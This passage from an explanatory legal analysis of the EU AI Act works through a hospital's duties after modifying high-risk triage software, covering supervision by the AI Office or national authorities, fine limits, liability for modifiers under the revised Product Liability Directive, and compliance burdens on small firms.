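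|---|---|---|---|
| Risk file | Adds hazards such as wrong or missed bookings | Known limitations and failures | The hospital has to find them by testing and may miss rare ones |
| Data checks | Documents the 60,000 visits and looks for under-represented patients | A description of the original data | The hospital cannot vouch for most of the training |
| Testing | Compares both versions by patient group and tests the bookings | Earlier results, test methods and technical access | The hospital must design its own tests and cannot reuse old results |
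| Human oversight | Decides which bookings a nurse must approve, and trains staff | The design of the existing controls | The hospital can do most of this alone |
| Documentation | Updates every part that the changes affect | The existing technical file | The hospital would have to reconstruct it, which may be impossible |
| Outside assessment | Applies to a notified body | Access for that body to data and, if necessary, the model | The body may be unable to certify the system |
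| Declaration and CE marking | Signs in its own name and marks the system | Nothing further | The hospital cannot properly sign if earlier steps are incomplete |
| Registration | Enters the modified system in the EU database | Nothing further | No separate obstacle |

Under the Act, a notified body may need full access to the training and test data and, as a last resort, to the model's parameters. If the vendor built its software on another company's language model, even the vendor may not have that access. The hospital would then depend on a company it has no contract with.

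Because the software was already high-risk, the vendor probably cannot rely on the exemption in Article 25(2). It may still invoke trade secrets, which the Act protects, or argue that the licence prohibited any modification. An authority could fine a vendor that withholds the file without good reason, but the fine would not give the hospital the file. Until it has the file, the hospital would have to return to the vendor's original version and follow the vendor's instructions, or ask the vendor to make the changes. If the vendor makes them, it remains the provider and already has most of the documents.

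The hospital might try to rely on the partial exemption in medical-device law for devices that a hospital makes and uses only in-house. It would have to show, among other things, that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. It is unclear how this exemption fits with the new rule favouring the product procedure, since under the exemption that procedure might involve no outside assessment.

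### Which authority is in charge

In addition to systems built by a model's own developer, the AI Office now supervises systems built by other companies in the developer's group and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The European Parliament and Council made this supervision exclusive. The exceptions for systems from the developer or its group cover Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

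| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| Recruitment tool sold by a subsidiary of the model's developer | AI Office |
| The same tool after an unrelated retailer has substantially modified it | National authority, because the retailer is now the provider |
| Triage software that is a medical device, whoever developed its model | National medical-device authority |
| Assistant built into a very large online platform | AI Office |

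A takeover can also change which authority supervises a system. If a model developer buys a company that sells a recruitment tool based on the developer's model, supervision passes to the AI Office even though the software is unchanged.

The AI Office supervises customers only if they belong to the provider's group. If an employer outside that group misuses a recruitment tool sold by the model's developer, a national authority therefore supervises the employer, while the AI Office supervises the developer. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. A case that depends on what the provider told the employer could need both authorities.

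The AI Office can inspect business premises, question staff, and order access to a system. It can accept binding commitments from a company instead of continuing a case. When a system under its supervision needs an outside assessment before release, the Office is responsible for that assessment, though notified bodies carry it out and the provider pays. These assessments mainly concern biometric systems, because national authorities still supervise Annex I products.

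### Fines

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for a GPAI provider. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The European Parliament and Council extended this rule to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the "medium-sized" category but generally have fewer than 750 employees.

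If the triage vendor has 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million, it can be fined at most €2.4 million for withholding documents. Before the amendment, the higher of the two limits would have applied to a company of that size, although withholding documents was not yet on the list of breaches. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. If the hospital is a public body, its member state decides to what extent authorities can fine it.

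The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies under its supervision that ignore its orders. For a company with annual turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum would be €500,000 a day.

### Liability for harm

An injured patient may be able to claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, under which anyone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove negligence. Putting a modified product into service is enough for liability, so the hospital could be liable even though it uses the triage system only on its own patients.

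The directive uses product safety law's test for a substantial modification where that law sets one. For a high-risk system, the AI Act's test usually applies, so the same change can trigger both a new assessment and a manufacturer's liability. If a claimant shows that a product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a hospital that skipped the reassessment would make a patient's case considerably easier to prove.

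A modifier is not liable if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence is straightforward if the hospital added a booking tool and the fault is in the vendor's screen display. The defence is much harder after fine-tuning, which can affect every answer. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base version of a modified model so that investigators can replay a harmful output. If the vendor's original software gives the injured patient the same wrong ranking, the fault probably existed before the hospital's training run. To make this comparison, the hospital needs lasting access to the original version, which it should secure in the licence.

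Hacker and Holweg propose that a company that becomes a new provider should also count as a new manufacturer, and vice versa. A company could then determine both with one analysis, and the tests it ran as a provider would help it defend itself in court. They would let small firms comply in simpler ways but keep them fully liable, since a patient's injury is just as serious when a small company causes it.

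Matching providers to manufacturers works well for substantially modified high-risk systems, where the definitions already overlap. For general-purpose models, it depends on who counts as a new provider. Hacker and Holweg assume their own test, which covers small training runs that create major new risks. If courts used the Commission's one-third compute indicator instead, a company that removed a chatbot's safeguards with little compute would be neither a provider nor a manufacturer, although it had caused the danger. A change of purpose can also make a company a provider, as when an employer uses an unchanged assistant to rank applicants, but the likely harm there is discrimination, which the directive does not cover.

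### Duties that small firms cannot perform

The hospital at least has doctors, a technical department and lawyers. A twelve-person recruitment agency that tells its staff to rank applicants with a general assistant has the same basic duties. In Hacker and Holweg's example, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of even a few candidates makes its company a provider at once, even though a person checks the result. They consider this route to provider status clear and easy to avoid, because staff should know which uses are high-risk, given the company's duty to ensure that they understand AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council have since weakened that duty, and companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge.

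Schnurr's worry about turning ordinary customers into providers is most serious for firms like this agency. Lawmakers have offered small firms a simplified documentation form and, unless they have partner or linked companies, a simpler quality management system. These reduce paperwork, but the agency still needs to know how the assistant's maker trained the model, and the maker may have excluded high-risk uses to avoid having to help. Without that information, the agency cannot perform its duty, and its only lawful course is to stop using the assistant for ranking.

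One could instead allocate duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, the principles on which *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* bases its argument. The agency controls the use and benefits from it, but the maker is far better able to test the model. This suggests that they should share the duties, which Article 25(2) provides for only when the maker has not opted out.

Contracts can fill part of the gap for firms with some bargaining power. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that model providers require customers to report modifications promptly, supply documentation, accept audits and cover fines that result from their own breaches. These terms protect the provider. A customer would instead want access to the technical file, notice of model changes, and help with reassessment at an agreed price. A hospital buying triage software for several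 sites may be able to negotiate such terms, but a twelve-person agency that subscribes to an assistant online will normally have to accept the provider's terms.
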